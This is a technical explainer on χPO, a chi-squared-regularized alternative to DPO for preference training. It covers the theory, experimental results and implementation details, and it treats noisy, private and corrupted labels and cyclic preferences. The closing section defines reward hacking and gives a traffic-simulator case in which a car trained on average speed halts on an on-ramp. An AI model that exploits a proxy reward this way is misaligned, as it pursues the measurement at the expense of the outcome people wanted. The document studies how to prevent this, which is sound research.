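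Zhao and colleagues score policies by the regularized objective and Huang and colleagues by true reward, so their results do not contradict each other.

For KL, the two papers also differ in which single policy must be covered. Huang and colleagues allow any comparator, such as the common response, which has a coverage coefficient of 2. Zhao and colleagues' theorem requires coverage of the best KL-regularized policy. In the example at β = 0.1, that policy gives the good rare response 94% of the time and has a coverage coefficient of 17.5. Ten comparisons are not enough to learn it, so the theorem guarantees little here. The theorem also applies to an algorithm with explicit pessimism, which DPO lacks.

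For chi-squared, coverage comes back as soon as we ask about true reward. Suppose a policy is within ε of the best regularized objective. Its objective is then at most ε below the comparator's, and the comparator's objective is its true reward minus its penalty. Therefore

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ ε + β · D_χ²(π* ‖ π_ref).

To make the second term no larger than ε, we need β = ε/D_χ². The requirement of 1/(βε) samples then becomes D_χ²/ε². Since D_χ² = (C^π* − 1)/2, this is on the order of C^π*/ε² for a poorly covered comparator, the same rate as in the guarantee for χPO. For example, raising the comparator's coefficient from 4 to 100 raises D_χ² from 1.5 to 49.5, so we need a β 33 times smaller and 33 times as many samples.

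The same calculation for KL gives a second term of only β · KL(π* ‖ π_ref), which is at most β · log C^π*. But lowering β also changes the policy that the data must cover, because the best KL-regularized policy moves toward the response with the highest true reward, however rare it is. To get a guarantee against well-covered comparators, a KL method needs an argument like that of Liu and colleagues, in which pessimism protects against every reward function that fits the data.

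Both ways to get pessimism with KL are difficult in practice, because the contest is hard to run and developers can only approximate the uncertainty estimate for a large neural network. χPO doesn't require the contest or the estimate.

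## How has χPO performed in language-model training?

χPO is easy to test on a language model because it uses the same data and the same two models as DPO, but there are few published tests. The most informative is an experiment by Huang and colleagues on summarizing Reddit posts. In that experiment, χPO did far better than DPO when training was long or regularization was weak, and about equally well at the settings people normally use for DPO.

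### The summarization experiment

The TL;DR dataset contains Reddit posts, pairs of short summaries, and human judgments of which summary in each pair is better. Huang and colleagues trained on 92,900 of these comparisons. Their reference policy was Pythia-1b, an open model with about one billion parameters, fine-tuned on example summaries. χPO and DPO used the same learning rate, batch size, schedule and optimizer.

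To score a trained policy, they had it summarize 512 posts in at most 200 tokens each, always picking the most likely next token. GPT-4o then compared each summary with the one in the dataset, in random order. The win rate is the share of comparisons that the policy's summary won. These are the win rates in percent after one, two and four epochs (passes through the training data), with standard errors over three random seeds:

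| β | Epochs | χPO | DPO | χPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3 | 55.8 ± 2.1 | 0.7 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6 | 50.3 ± 0.8 | 5.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6 | 38.0 ± 0.7 | 10.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6 | 14.7 ± 3.9 | 35.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3 | 3.4 ± 1.5 | 49.4 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 0.5 ± 0.2 | 51.1 |

Huang and colleagues consider β = 0.05 and one epoch to be standard for DPO. At that setting, χPO's lead of 0.7 points is well below the standard error of the difference, which is about 2.5 points. Its leads after two and four epochs are both more than five standard errors. After four epochs at β = 0.005, DPO's summaries win about one in 200 comparisons, while χPO's still win about half.

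The standard errors are rough because they come from only three seeds. They may also be too small, because if every run used the same posts, they would not include the sampling error from the choice of posts. With 512 comparisons, that error is about 2.2 points for a win rate near 50%. An error of this size could not explain the gaps at β = 0.005.

The table is therefore good evidence that χPO tolerates poor tuning better than DPO. It is much weaker evidence that χPO produces a better model when both are well tuned, because the best win rates were 56.5 for χPO and 55.8 for DPO. One epoch of DPO gave about the same win rate as two epochs of χPO. A smaller β weakens the penalty and in theory reduces the bias, but χPO's best win rate at β = 0.005 was 52.8, lower than its best at β = 0.05.

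χPO can also deteriorate. At β = 0.05 its win rate was 8.5 points lower after four epochs than after one. Huang and colleagues write that χPO is robust over two orders of magnitude of β, but 0.05 and 0.005 differ by only one. In the main text of the conference version, Huang and colleagues claim robust performance at all the settings they tried, which still seems generous given the four-epoch result.

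### How far the policies moved

Huang and colleagues also measured the win rate every 250 steps over two epochs. DPO peaked after about half an epoch and then got worse, while χPO kept improving until it levelled off during the second epoch. At the same β, χPO stayed much closer than DPO to the reference policy, based on estimated KL divergence averaged over two seeds.

They take the lower divergence as a sign that χPO balances the two kinds of error better. However, a stronger penalty should also keep the model closer to the reference model, even if the penalty's shape is no better. In the earlier four-response example, DPO did best with a β about four times as large as χPO's. The summarization experiment has no DPO runs with β above 0.05, so we can't tell whether DPO at 0.1 or 0.2 would also have held up over four epochs. Plotting win rate against KL divergence at several values of β for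 each method would separate the two explanations.

The experiment is also only a loose test of the theorem. The theorem assumes that the reference policy wrote both responses in every pair, but the TL;DR comparisons date from 2020, three years before the Pythia models. The theorem also implies that χPO is never much worse than the reference policy. The win-rate table doesn't show whether this held, because it compares policies only with the dataset's summaries and has no row for the reference policy.

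### The link function used in training

If training raises the log-probability of each token by 0.1 on average, the log ratio of a 200-token response is 20, so z is e²⁰, or about 485 million. At β = 0.05, χPO's theoretical link function gives this response an implicit reward of about 24 million. By comparison, a reward gap of 5 already implies a near-certain preference.

Because such ratios sometimes made training unstable, Huang and colleagues replaced the theoretical link with

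φ̃(z) = exp(clip(α · log z)) + γ · log z,

where the clip keeps α · log z between −88 and 20. Without the clip, this is z^α + γ log z. Setting α and γ to 1 gives the standard χPO link, and a smaller α makes the first term grow more slowly. In the example with a log ratio of 20, α = 1/4 shrinks the first term from 485 million to e⁵, or about 148.

The lower limit of −88 prevents numerical underflow, since e⁻⁸⁸ is close to the smallest number that 32-bit arithmetic can store at full precision. Huang and colleagues justify the upper limit by noting that the optimal policy's density ratio can't exceed about 1 + R_max/β. But the limit of 20 is far looser than this bound. At β = 0.05 and α = 1, the two would match only if rewards ranged up to 24 million. The upper limit therefore protects against numerical problems but adds almost no pessimism.

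### Five of the six settings used a weaker penalty

Huang and colleagues say they tried α = 1/4 and α = 1, each with γ = 0.1 and γ = 1. Their list of final settings has different values of α:

| β | Epochs | α as listed | Likely exponent of z | γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 1.25 | 1/4 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 2.00 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 1.25 | 1/4 | 0.1 |
| 0.005 | 1, 2 and 4 | 1.25 | 1/4 | 0.1 |

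The listed values are almost certainly 1 + α. Huang and colleagues describe the penalty as a (1 + α)-divergence with α no larger than 1, and adding 1 to the two values they searched gives the listed values, 1.25 and 2. If so, only the run with β = 0.05 and two epochs used a chi-squared penalty, while the other five used a penalty between KL and chi-squared.

The weaker penalty allows much larger density ratios. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the most by which the optimal policy can multiply a response's probability is:

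| Link function | β = 0.05 | β = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| z + log z (standard χPO) | 18 | 196 |
| z^(1/4) + log z | 16,000 | 1.1 billion |
| z^(1/4) + 0.1 log z | 154,000 | 1.6 billion |
| log z (DPO) | 485 million | 7 × 10⁸⁶ |

At β = 0.05, the weaker penalty still protects well against the overrated response that π_ref gives once in a billion times. The optimal policy gives that response at most 0.015% of the time, compared with 33% under KL. But at β = 0.005 with γ = 0.1, the optimal policy under the weaker penalty gives it practically every time, as it does under KL. Standard χPO would give it about 2 times in 10 million at that β.

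The weaker penalty can be even looser than DPO's for small changes. If a response's log ratio rises by a small amount δ, its implicit reward rises by βδ under DPO and by β(αz^α + γ)δ under the practical link. With α = 1/4 and γ = 0.1, the increase under the practical link is smaller than DPO's until the density ratio z reaches about 168, and larger after that. Below that ratio, the policy therefore has to move further than under DPO to produce the same small increase in implicit reward.

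Huang and colleagues say that penalties of this kind also have single-policy guarantees, with slightly worse rates. At α = 1/4 the rate seems considerably worse. Suppose reward errors are at most 1. The Cauchy–Schwarz step in the chi-squared argument then becomes, by Hölder's inequality,

E_π[|e|] ≤ (E_ref[z^(5/4)])^(4/5) · (E_ref[e²])^(1/5).

The mean squared error shrinks like 1/n, so the bound on the policy's shortfall shrinks like n^(−1/5), even with the best β. Halving that bound takes 32 times as many comparisons, versus four times as many under chi-squared regularization.

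Only one row of the win-rate table therefore tests the penalty in the theorem. In that row, χPO won 56.1% of comparisons and DPO won 50.3%, a clear difference, but at a single β and a single length of training. The other rows show that a link function with a term growing like a small power of z can also prevent collapse, but they provide less evidence about chi-squared in particular.

The changing settings also make it hard to compare training lengths in the table. At β = 0.05, the runs with one, two and four epochs each used a different link function. Part of the drop to 48.0 may come from the lower γ rather than the longer training.

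### The extra tuning

χPO had four combinations of α and γ to choose from at each β, and DPO had one version. Trying more versions gives a method more chances to get lucky. If the four combinations were really equally good and each measured win rate had a standard error of 1.5 points, the best of the four would look about 1.5 points better than average. That is twice χPO's lead at the standard DPO setting. It is small compared with the 10-point lead after four epochs at β = 0.05, and negligible compared with the leads at β = 0.005.

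This estimate assumes that Huang and colleagues chose the settings using the same win rates they reported, but they don't say how they chose them. Tuning on a separate set of posts would have removed the advantage, and searching over more values of β would have given DPO a comparable chance.

### Why DPO collapsed at the smaller β

The collapse happens partly because DPO has to move the policy very far when β is small. To match an 88% preference at β = 0.005, the log ratios of the two responses must differ by 400.

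DPO can't reach a log-ratio gap of 400 just by making the preferred response more likely. If π_ref gives each token of a 200-token response a probability of 50%, the response has a log-probability of about −139. Since no probability can exceed 1, its log ratio can rise by at most 139. The rejected response must therefore become less likely by a factor of at least e²⁶¹. Long before the gap reaches 400, training can move probability away from both responses and towards text that isn't in the preference data.

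With the link function that Huang and colleagues used at this β, the preferred response needs a log ratio of only about 24 if the rejected response's probability doesn't change. Over 200 tokens, that makes each token about 13% more likely. Making the rejected response less likely is a poor way to increase the margin, because the link is close to 0.1 · log z at small density ratios. A given reduction in log-probability therefore adds only a tenth as much as it would in DPO.

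This probably explains much of the gap, though the experiment doesn't isolate it. If so, the choice of γ matters more in practice than the theorem suggests. In any case, DPO at β = 0.005 is a fairly extreme baseline, since this β is below the usual range.

### An independent test on larger models

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) tested χPO against the paper's own method, PEPO. PEPO splits the preference data into parts and trains a separate DPO-style policy on each. When generating text, it gives each token the lowest probability that any of these policies assigns to it, then rescales the probabilities. A response that only one policy favours therefore stays unlikely. This is another form of pessimism, which uses disagreement between policies to measure uncertainty.

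They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses from many different language models, with GPT-4's scores. Each trained model then answered the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model compared its answers with those of the starting model. The win rates in percent, at the best epoch for each method, were:

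| Model | PEPO | χPO | DPO plus supervised loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion | 76.1 ± 1.5 | 70.7 ± 1.6 | 69.7 ± 1.6 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 87.2 ± 1.2 | 82.8 ± 1.3 | 72.4 ± 1.6 |

χPO improved both models substantially, though PEPO improved them more. Compared with DPO plus a supervised loss, χPO scored 10 points higher on Mistral and had no clear lead on Llama. The supervised loss's lack of a general theoretical guarantee therefore mattered little in the Llama run. The standard errors reflect variation between prompts, and all the runs used a single random seed, so repeating the training might change the rankings somewhat.

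Choosing the best epoch for each method also removes much of χPO's intended benefit from the comparison, because it assumes ideal stopping and overoptimization appears in later epochs. Barla and colleagues did follow plain DPO through training, and its win rate rose for a few epochs and then dropped sharply on every model. PEPO's win rate rose and then stabilized when it combined enough policies.

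Their χPO runs used β = 0.1, γ = 1 and R_max = 10, and updated a small set of added parameters instead of the whole network. They did not report a search over these values for χPO, but they tried several ensemble sizes for PEPO. PEPO runs several policies to generate each token, so a model trained with χPO needs less compute to generate text.

### When the reference policy did not write the data

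Barla and colleagues attribute PEPO's lead partly to the source of the data. χPO measures coverage by the density ratio to π_ref, but the reliability of the reward estimate depends on how often a response appears in the dataset. If other models wrote the responses, their frequencies in the dataset can differ greatly from their probabilities under π_ref, and χPO loses its guarantee. Developers often train on such data because they can reuse a public dataset instead of collecting judgments of their own model's responses.

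A simulation isolated the problem using three possible responses with average rewards of 1, 1.5 and 1. The second response, the best one, appeared in the dataset 93% of the time. When π_ref matched the dataset, χPO and PEPO both beat DPO. When the dataset stayed the same but π_ref was changed to give the best response only 0.025% of the time and the third response 99.95% of the time, PEPO still found the best response, but χPO failed.

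A calculation shows that even with exact average rewards, χPO's optimal policy at their β of 0.001 would give the best response only about 12% of the time. The reward gap of 0.5 makes that response about 495 times as likely as it was initially, but it started out so unlikely that it remains rare. More data of the same kind would not help unless the developer also lowered β.

The opposite mismatch is also dangerous. If π_ref often gives a response that the dataset hardly contains, that response's density ratio can never be large, so a chi-squared penalty does little to discourage it even when its estimated reward is badly wrong. Training the reference policy on the dataset's responses first might help by making it resemble the models that wrote them, but this may be hard when the responses come from a much stronger model.

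### Few others compare against χPO

Researchers who propose new variants of DPO seldom include χPO in their comparisons. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) lists DPO and eight of its variants, but not χPO, as baselines for Llama and Mistral models. The eight methods in *ξ-DPO* (2026) and the eleven in *LSC-DPO* (2026) don't include it either. One follow-up that builds on χPO, *SquareχPO*, is described in its paper as a theoretical study of corrupted and private labels.

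The evidence from language models therefore consists mainly of one experiment by χPO's inventors and one by the inventors of a competing method, both on models with at most 8 billion parameters. χPO also seems to have no public implementation, which may be one reason so few people have tested it. Huang and colleagues built their implementation on the DPO trainer in TRL, a widely used open-source library.

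Both experiments also report plain win rates, which don't correct for response length. Preference training can make responses longer, and judges may favour longer responses, so part of any method's gain over the starting model could come from length. *LSC-DPO* therefore uses a length-controlled win rate as its main measure on AlpacaEval 2.

### Implementing χPO

The practical link function takes two lines for each response:

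```
log_z = sum(logp) - sum(logp_ref)
phi   = exp(clip(alpha * log_z, -88, 20)) + gamma * log_z
```

In this code, α should be 1/4 for the weaker penalty and 1 for the chi-squared penalty. Copying either listed value, 1.25 or 2.00, would make the penalty stronger than chi-squared. For a density ratio of 1,000, the first term would be about 5,600 instead of 5.6 for the weaker penalty, and one million instead of 1,000 for the chi-squared penalty.

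Precision matters more in χPO than in DPO because the formula adds a probability ratio, which can be huge, to its much smaller logarithm. Many training runs use bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which neighbouring values near 1,000 are 4 to 8 apart. The sums and the exponential should therefore use at least 32 bits. Even 32-bit values are 32 apart near a ratio of e²⁰, so when α = γ = 1, adding the logarithm, which is 20, raises the total by 32.

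The two clips can also stop χPO from correcting its worst mistakes. With the settings of Barla and colleagues (β = 0.1 and R_max = 10), if the preferred response still has a density ratio of 1, the margin falls below −20 once the rejected response's ratio passes about 196. The margin is then outside the clip's range, and training on this pair no longer corrects the policy. A 200-token response reaches a ratio of 196 if its log-probability rises by an average of only 0.026 per token. It makes sense to record how many pairs fall outside the clip during training, and to raise R_max or β if many of them have negative margins.

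If both responses have density ratios large enough to exceed the clip on the exponential, their exponential terms are equal and cancel. The loss then becomes the DPO loss with a strength of γβ, so the chi-squared term no longer distinguishes between responses with the largest density ratios.

The loss on held-out comparisons is a poor guide for choosing β and deciding when to stop training. Barla and colleagues found that stopping DPO where this loss was lowest gave a worse model than stopping later, and that higher losses often accompanied better win rates. Judging fresh responses from several checkpoints is safer. This also works for DPO, which did about as well as χPO in the summarization experiment when training stopped after one epoch. χPO's robustness to a poor choice of β or stopping point is most useful when a developer can run only a few such evaluations.

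## Does the guarantee survive noisy labels, private labels and inconsistent preferences?

χPO's guarantee assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the dataset records them faithfully. In practice, annotators click the wrong button, someone may submit false judgments on purpose, and a developer may randomize the answers to protect the people who gave them. Preferences can also run in cycles, which no reward function can express. Noisy labels make the bound worse, but it still depends only on how well the data cover the comparator. Cyclic preferences take that property away.

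### Private labels

A choice between two answers about money, health or politics can reveal something about the person who made it. *Randomized response*, a survey technique from 1965, hides the choice by sometimes reversing it. The dataset records the true label with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and the opposite label otherwise, so a smaller ε gives more privacy.

*Local label differential privacy* at level ε requires that changing the true label never changes the probability of any recorded label by more than a factor of e^ε. Suppose ε = 1 and someone prefers response A to response B. The recorded label is A with probability 73%, and it would still be A with probability 27% if the person had preferred B. The ratio of these probabilities is e, the largest the definition allows. An observer who thought both preferences equally likely before seeing the label "A" can be only 73% sure that the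 person prefers A.

A learner can correct for this noise because its rate is public. If we write the labels as +1 for A and −1 for B, the average recorded label for someone who prefers A is 0.73 − 0.27 = 0.46. Multiplying by

c(ε) = (e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1),

which is 2.16 at ε = 1, brings the average back to 1. But each corrected label is now 2.16 or −2.16, so the data are noisier, and the learner needs c(ε)² times as many comparisons. That is about 5 times as many at ε = 1 and 17 times as many at ε = 0.5. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) finds the same loss of effective data for a pessimistic method with a KL penalty, so this cost has nothing to do with the choice of divergence.

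*SquareχPO* builds the correction into χPO by replacing the log loss with a squared loss on the preference probability:

L(π) = Σ (2p − 1 − c(ε) · y)², where p = σ(clip[β φ(z₁) − β φ(z₂)]).

Here z₁ and z₂ are the density ratios of the two responses, p is the policy's implied probability that a person prefers the first, and y is the recorded label, +1 or −1. Without privacy, c(ε) = 1, and each term is four times the Brier score, which is the squared gap between p and the label rewritten as 1 or 0.

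The link function φ is still that of χPO. Label noise affects only one step of the proof, the one that bounds the error in estimated reward gaps between responses from π_ref. The remaining steps carry over, so with a suitable β the shortfall satisfies

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≲ κ · c(ε) · √(log(|Π|/δ)/n), where κ = e^(2·R_max) · (V_max/R_max) · √(C^π*).

For privacy alone, Weng, He and Zhou (2025), in *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment*, get the same rate by keeping χPO's log loss and applying it to the probability of the *recorded* label. At ε = 1, for example, if a policy implies an 88% preference for A, the predicted probability that the dataset records A is 68%. The paper's experiments compared three losses on GPT-2 Large at ε = 0.5, and the average win rates against the starting policy were all between 63.8% and 65.8%.

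The same mathematics applies when annotators make random mistakes at a known rate. If they reverse 10% of labels, c is 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25, and 56% more data makes up for the errors.

### Corrupted labels

Deliberate corruption is harder to handle. In *Huber corruption*, each label has probability α of coming from an arbitrary distribution, which an adversary may choose, instead of the true one. Nothing marks which labels are false, so rescaling can't correct for them.

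A bounded loss limits how much each false label can matter. Suppose a dataset compares a good response with a bad one many times, people prefer the good one 99.9% of the time, and an adversary makes 10% of the labels favour the bad one. The learner must choose between the true reward function, which predicts 99.9%, and a wrong one, which predicts 70%:

| Reward function | Average log loss | Average Brier score |
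|---|---|---|
| True (predicts 99.9%) | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Wrong (predicts 70%) | 0.44 | 0.13 |

Minimizing the log loss selects the wrong function, while minimizing the Brier score selects the true one. Each false label adds 6.9 to the true function's log loss, whereas the Brier score for a label can never exceed 1. χPO's clipping also limits its log loss, but only to about 2·R_max, which is 20 at the R_max of 10 that Barla and colleagues used.

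However, the squared loss doesn't identify false labels. If the class also contained a function that predicts 90%, that function would minimize both losses, because 90% is the frequency in the corrupted data. The squared loss can also slow training. If the policy gives the recorded preference a 1% chance, the log loss pushes the margin with a strength of 0.99, and the squared loss with a strength of only 0.02. The weaker push helps when the label is false, but when the policy is wrong, training corrects the mistake very slowly. The theorems describe the policy that minimizes the loss, so they don't account for slow training.

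Corruption adds a term to the bound that more data cannot shrink. Its size, before multiplying by κ, depends on whether the corruption happens before or after the randomization:

| Order | Original analysis in *SquareχPO* | Weng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption, then privacy | √α | α |
| Privacy, then corruption | √(c(ε) · α) | c(ε) · α |

A label falsified before randomization goes through the same noise as a true one. A label falsified afterwards does more damage, because the learner multiplies it by c(ε), which is about 4 at ε = 0.5. The algorithm is the same in both cases and doesn't need to know α or the order. Weng and colleagues improved only the analysis, and they show that the dependence on α and ε can't be improved further.

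The factor κ still makes the bound weak. With R_max = 1, V_max = 2 and a comparator with a coverage coefficient of 4, κ is about 30. Leaving out constants, the new bound is useful only if α is below about 3%, and the original one only if α is below about 0.1%. Because the reward error no longer goes to zero, the best β doesn't either, so a developer with corrupted labels should stop lowering β at some point, however much data arrives.

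It is still unknown whether the log loss has a comparable guarantee under Huber corruption. For online training, Weng and colleagues prove bounds with the same dependence on α and ε. Their online method uses a KL penalty and deliberately explores new responses, and its bounds depend on how hard the policy class is to explore rather than on a fixed dataset's coverage.

The bounded loss also helps when the prompts and responses are sensitive, not just the labels. Under *central* differential privacy, a trusted developer holds the raw data, and the trained policy must not reveal much about any single record. *SquareχPO* does this by drawing a policy at random, with probability proportional to exp(−ε · L/8), where L is the policy's loss. Changing one record changes L by at most 4, so it has little effect on the draw. At ε = 0.1, the privacy factor in the bound is about 4, compared with 20 for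 randomized labels. But the draw requires comparing the losses of all policies in the class, which nobody can do for a large network.

*SquareχPO* reports a small experiment with GPT-2 Large and 1,697 synthetic questions about financial decisions, using ε = 0.5 and α = 0.1. When corruption came before privacy, the squared loss won 67.0% of comparisons with the starting policy and χPO's log loss won 64.2%. When privacy came first, the figures were 60.0% and 59.8%. The paper lists standard deviations of 0.02 to 0.05 over five seeds. These must be fractions, meaning 2 to 5 percentage points, because the result on just one of the roughly 170 test prompts changes a win rate by 0.6 points. The squared loss's larger lead, 2.8 points, is therefore only about one standard error.

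The order in which the noise was applied made a bigger difference. Corruption always reversed the original label in this simulation, so the settings imply that 40% of the final labels were wrong when corruption came first and 44% when it came second.

### Corruption together with a bias toward length

Preference data also tend to reward long answers. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO*, address corruption, overoptimization and length in one loss, DPO-COV. It keeps DPO's KL penalty and has no chi-squared term. It counters overoptimization with the supervised loss of Liu and colleagues, which raises the probability of preferred responses.

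To discourage long answers, they subtract ω times the number of tokens from the reward when choosing the policy. The margin for a pair becomes

ω · (length of y⁺ − length of y⁻) + β · (log z⁺ − log z⁻).

If the preferred response is 200 tokens longer and ω = 0.0005, length accounts for 0.1 of the margin. At β = 0.05, the difference in log ratios can then be 2 smaller, so the policy doesn't have to favour the longer response as strongly. The same derivation would work for χPO, with φ in place of the logarithm, though there seems to be no published test of this combination.

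To handle corruption, the method adds an unknown error to each pair's reward gap and estimates these errors along with the policy, with a penalty of λ times their size. Solving for the errors shows that no pair can push its margin with strength greater than λ, whereas in ordinary DPO that strength can approach 1.

Their theorem bounds the shortfall in an objective equal to reward minus the length and KL penalties. The bound shrinks like 1/√n, up to a logarithmic factor, if the total size of the true errors grows no faster than log n. If a fixed share α of labels is corrupt, the total grows in proportion to n and the bound keeps a term of order √α, as in the original analysis of SquareχPO. The theorem also assumes that the set of reward functions is convex, the kind of assumption Huang and colleagues criticize in the work of Liu and colleagues.

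The theorem also doesn't show that the corruption component helps. It requires the cap λ to be at least σ(R), where R is the largest possible reward. Every policy it considers has margins of at least −R, so no pair's gradient weight exceeds σ(R) and the cap never takes effect. The theorem therefore shows only that the method tolerates some corruption even without this component.

The experiments do use smaller values of λ, 0.7 for the full method and 0.1 for the version with only the corruption component. Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 7,000 comparisons and measured length-controlled win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0, in percent:

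| Method | Original labels | 25% of labels reversed |
|---|---|---|
| DPO-COV (all three components) | 7.61 | 6.50 |
| Corruption component only | 7.04 | 6.80 |
| Length component only | 7.30 | 6.38 |
| Supervised loss only | 5.50 | 5.92 |
| DPO | 6.29 | 6.03 |

The full method did best on the original labels, but the corruption component alone did best on the corrupted ones. The supervised loss alone did worse than DPO on both sets of labels. The table has no error bars, and with 805 prompts the sampling error of a 7% win rate is up to about 0.9 points, so most of these differences could be due to chance. DPO-COV also scored highest on four of five mathematics and reasoning tests. χPO was not among the baselines.

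### When no reward explains the preferences

A group of people can have cyclic preferences even if each member is consistent. Suppose three annotators rank three responses as A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of comparisons for each pair would give all three responses the same reward, so a policy that always answers A would score as well as any other.

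Game theory offers a different goal. Let

ℓ(π, π′) = 2 · P(π beats π′) − 1,

which is 1 if π always wins, −1 if it always loses, and 0 for a tie. A *minimax winner* is a policy whose worst result against any opponent is as good as possible. In the example, it gives each response a third of the time, which ties with every opponent. The *duality gap* measures how far a policy is from this goal:

DG(π̂) = max over π of ℓ(π, π̂) − min over π of ℓ(π̂, π).

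Since one side's gain is the other's loss, the gap equals twice the best opponent's advantage. It is 0 for a minimax winner and at most 2. A policy that always answers A loses to C two thirds of the time, so C has an advantage of 1/3 and the gap is 2/3.

### Why covering one good policy is no longer enough

Huang and colleagues proved that, for general preferences, single-policy concentrability is not enough to guarantee a small duality gap (Theorem 7.1). For any algorithm and any amount of data, there is a problem where the expected duality gap is at least 1/8, even though π_ref gives a minimax winner's response half the time.

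Their construction has four responses. The reference policy gives A and B half the time each and never gives C or D. A, B and C all tie with one another, so the data contain only coin flips between A and B. The true preferences involving D follow one of two patterns:

| Opponent of D | First pattern | Second pattern |
|---|---|---|
| A | Tie | D always wins |
| B | D always wins | Tie |
| C | C always wins | D always wins |

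Always answering A is a minimax winner under the first pattern, and always answering B is one under the second, each with a coverage coefficient of 2. But the data look the same under both patterns, so the learner can't determine which policy is safe. The best compromise answers B half the time and C and D a quarter of the time each, and its gap is 1/2 under either pattern. The theorem's 1/8 is therefore lower than the true limit in this example.

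With Bradley–Terry rewards, the learner could have picked either A or B, because ties between them would show that their rewards are equal, and D wouldn't affect the value of a policy that never produces it. In a game, a policy's quality depends on its opponents, including responses that are missing from the data.

### Iterative χPO

Huang and colleagues also give an algorithm, Iterative χPO, that works when the data cover enough of the relevant opponents. It has the following steps:

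1. Fit a preference model ℓ̂, which takes a prompt and two responses and estimates ℓ for them, by least squares on the labelled comparisons.
2. Collect m further prompts without labels, and draw two responses to each from π_ref.
3. Start with the reference policy. In each round, draw a response b from the current policy and define the reward of any response a as ℓ̂(x, a, b), its estimated advantage over b.
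4. Update the policy by least-squares regression on the unlabelled pairs, so that its implicit rewards move toward the new rewards.
5. After T rounds, return an equal mixture of all the policies.

The update uses χPO's link function. If G is the gap β · (φ(z) − φ(z′)) between two responses' implicit rewards, the ideal update is

G_new = G_old + (η/(1 + η)) · (reward gap − G_old).

With a step size η of 0.01, each round closes about 1% of the distance to the latest reward gap. In the example with three annotators, a policy that mostly answers A would give C a reward of about 1/3 and B about −1/3, so the next update would move toward C. Once C became common, updates would start to move toward B. The policies can therefore cycle among the three answers, which is why the algorithm returns a mixture of the policies.

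The mixed penalty again keeps density ratios from becoming very large. With the recommended settings, the guarantee is

DG(π̂) ≲ min over C ≥ 1 of { missed(C) + C · (V_max · log(|Π|/δ)/√m + log(|Π||𝓛|/δ)/√n) },

where 𝓛 is the class of preference models. The term missed(C) compares two opponents of π̂. One is the strongest opponent in the policy class, and the other is the strongest whose chi-squared divergence from π_ref is at most C on every prompt. The term is the difference between their advantages. It is small if some well-covered opponent is nearly as strong as the best one.

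This condition is stronger than single-policy concentrability but weaker than requiring π_ref to cover every policy. It fails in the four-response example because beating the learned policy requires C or D, which π_ref never generates. A developer can't check the condition before training because it depends on the learned policy.

If every policy in the class has a divergence of at most C, no policy is left out, and the bound implies that on the order of C²/ε² comparisons are enough for a gap of ε, ignoring logarithmic factors. (Huang and colleagues write C/ε², but C multiplies the whole error term in their theorem.) V_max appears only in the term that shrinks with m, so more unlabelled prompts can offset it.

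*SquareχPO* extends the algorithm to private and corrupted labels. Only the first step uses labels, so only the preference model has to change.

Iterative χPO is much less convenient than χPO because it needs a separate preference model, fresh samples from the policy and many rounds of training. Huang and colleagues did not test it.

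## Does a chi-squared penalty prevent reward hacking in reinforcement learning?

A developer with an explicit reward function can subtract a chi-squared penalty from it and train the policy by reinforcement learning, without a link function or a KL term. The reward function might be a model learned from comparisons or a handwritten formula, such as the average speed of traffic. A handwritten formula can have errors that no amount of data will fix. Researchers usually call it *reward hacking* when a policy exploits errors like these.

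### Smoothing the penalty

For learned rewards, Huang and colleagues offer χ²-RLHF, their alternative to χPO that avoids V_max. Once the reward model r̂ is fitted, the method looks for the policy that maximizes the average over m unlabelled prompts of

E_π[r̂(x, y)] − β · E_π[z/(1 + ηz)].

With η = 0, the second average would be the coverage coefficient. A small positive η hardly changes moderate density ratios but caps large ones at 1/η.

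The cap is necessary because training estimates the penalty from a sample of prompts, and a single prompt can dominate the true average. Suppose a policy copies π_ref except on one prompt in 1,000, where it always gives a response that π_ref gives once in a million times. Its coverage coefficient is about 1,000, so at β = 0.05 the true penalty is about 50. But a sample of 500 prompts misses that prompt 61% of the time, and the estimated penalty is then 0.05. Huang and colleagues set η = β/(8·R_max), which is 0.00625 here if the largest reward, R_max, is 1. The true penalty is then 0.058, and a sample that misses the prompt gives an estimate of 0.050, so it is no longer misleading. The cap still deters rare responses, because the penalty on a response can reach β/η = 8·R_max.

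The guarantee has the same form as χPO's, with R_max in place of V_max and two additional error terms. One, R_max · √(log(|Π|/δ)/m), comes from sampling prompts, and the other comes from imperfect optimization. According to Huang and colleagues, without smoothing the guarantee would have to depend on the largest density ratio in the policy class, even with bounded rewards.

Their experiments covered only χPO. The main evidence on chi-squared penalties in reinforcement learning comes from Laidlaw and colleagues, who also allow for handwritten rewards.

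### What counts as reward hacking

People usually design a proxy reward by picturing ordinary behaviour and choosing something that tracks their real goal under it. When people drive normally, faster traffic means shorter commutes, so average speed is a sensible proxy for commute time. Laidlaw and colleagues formalize this idea by calling a proxy *r-correlated* with the true reward if the two have a correlation of r > 0 over the states and actions that a reference policy (their "base policy") produces. The proxy can still be arbitrarily wrong in situations that the reference policy rarely or never reaches.

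Reward hacking then means that a policy optimized for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. In a traffic simulator, a car trained to maximize average speed stopped on a highway on-ramp and stayed there. Traffic on the highway moved freely, but the cars behind it on the ramp were stuck.

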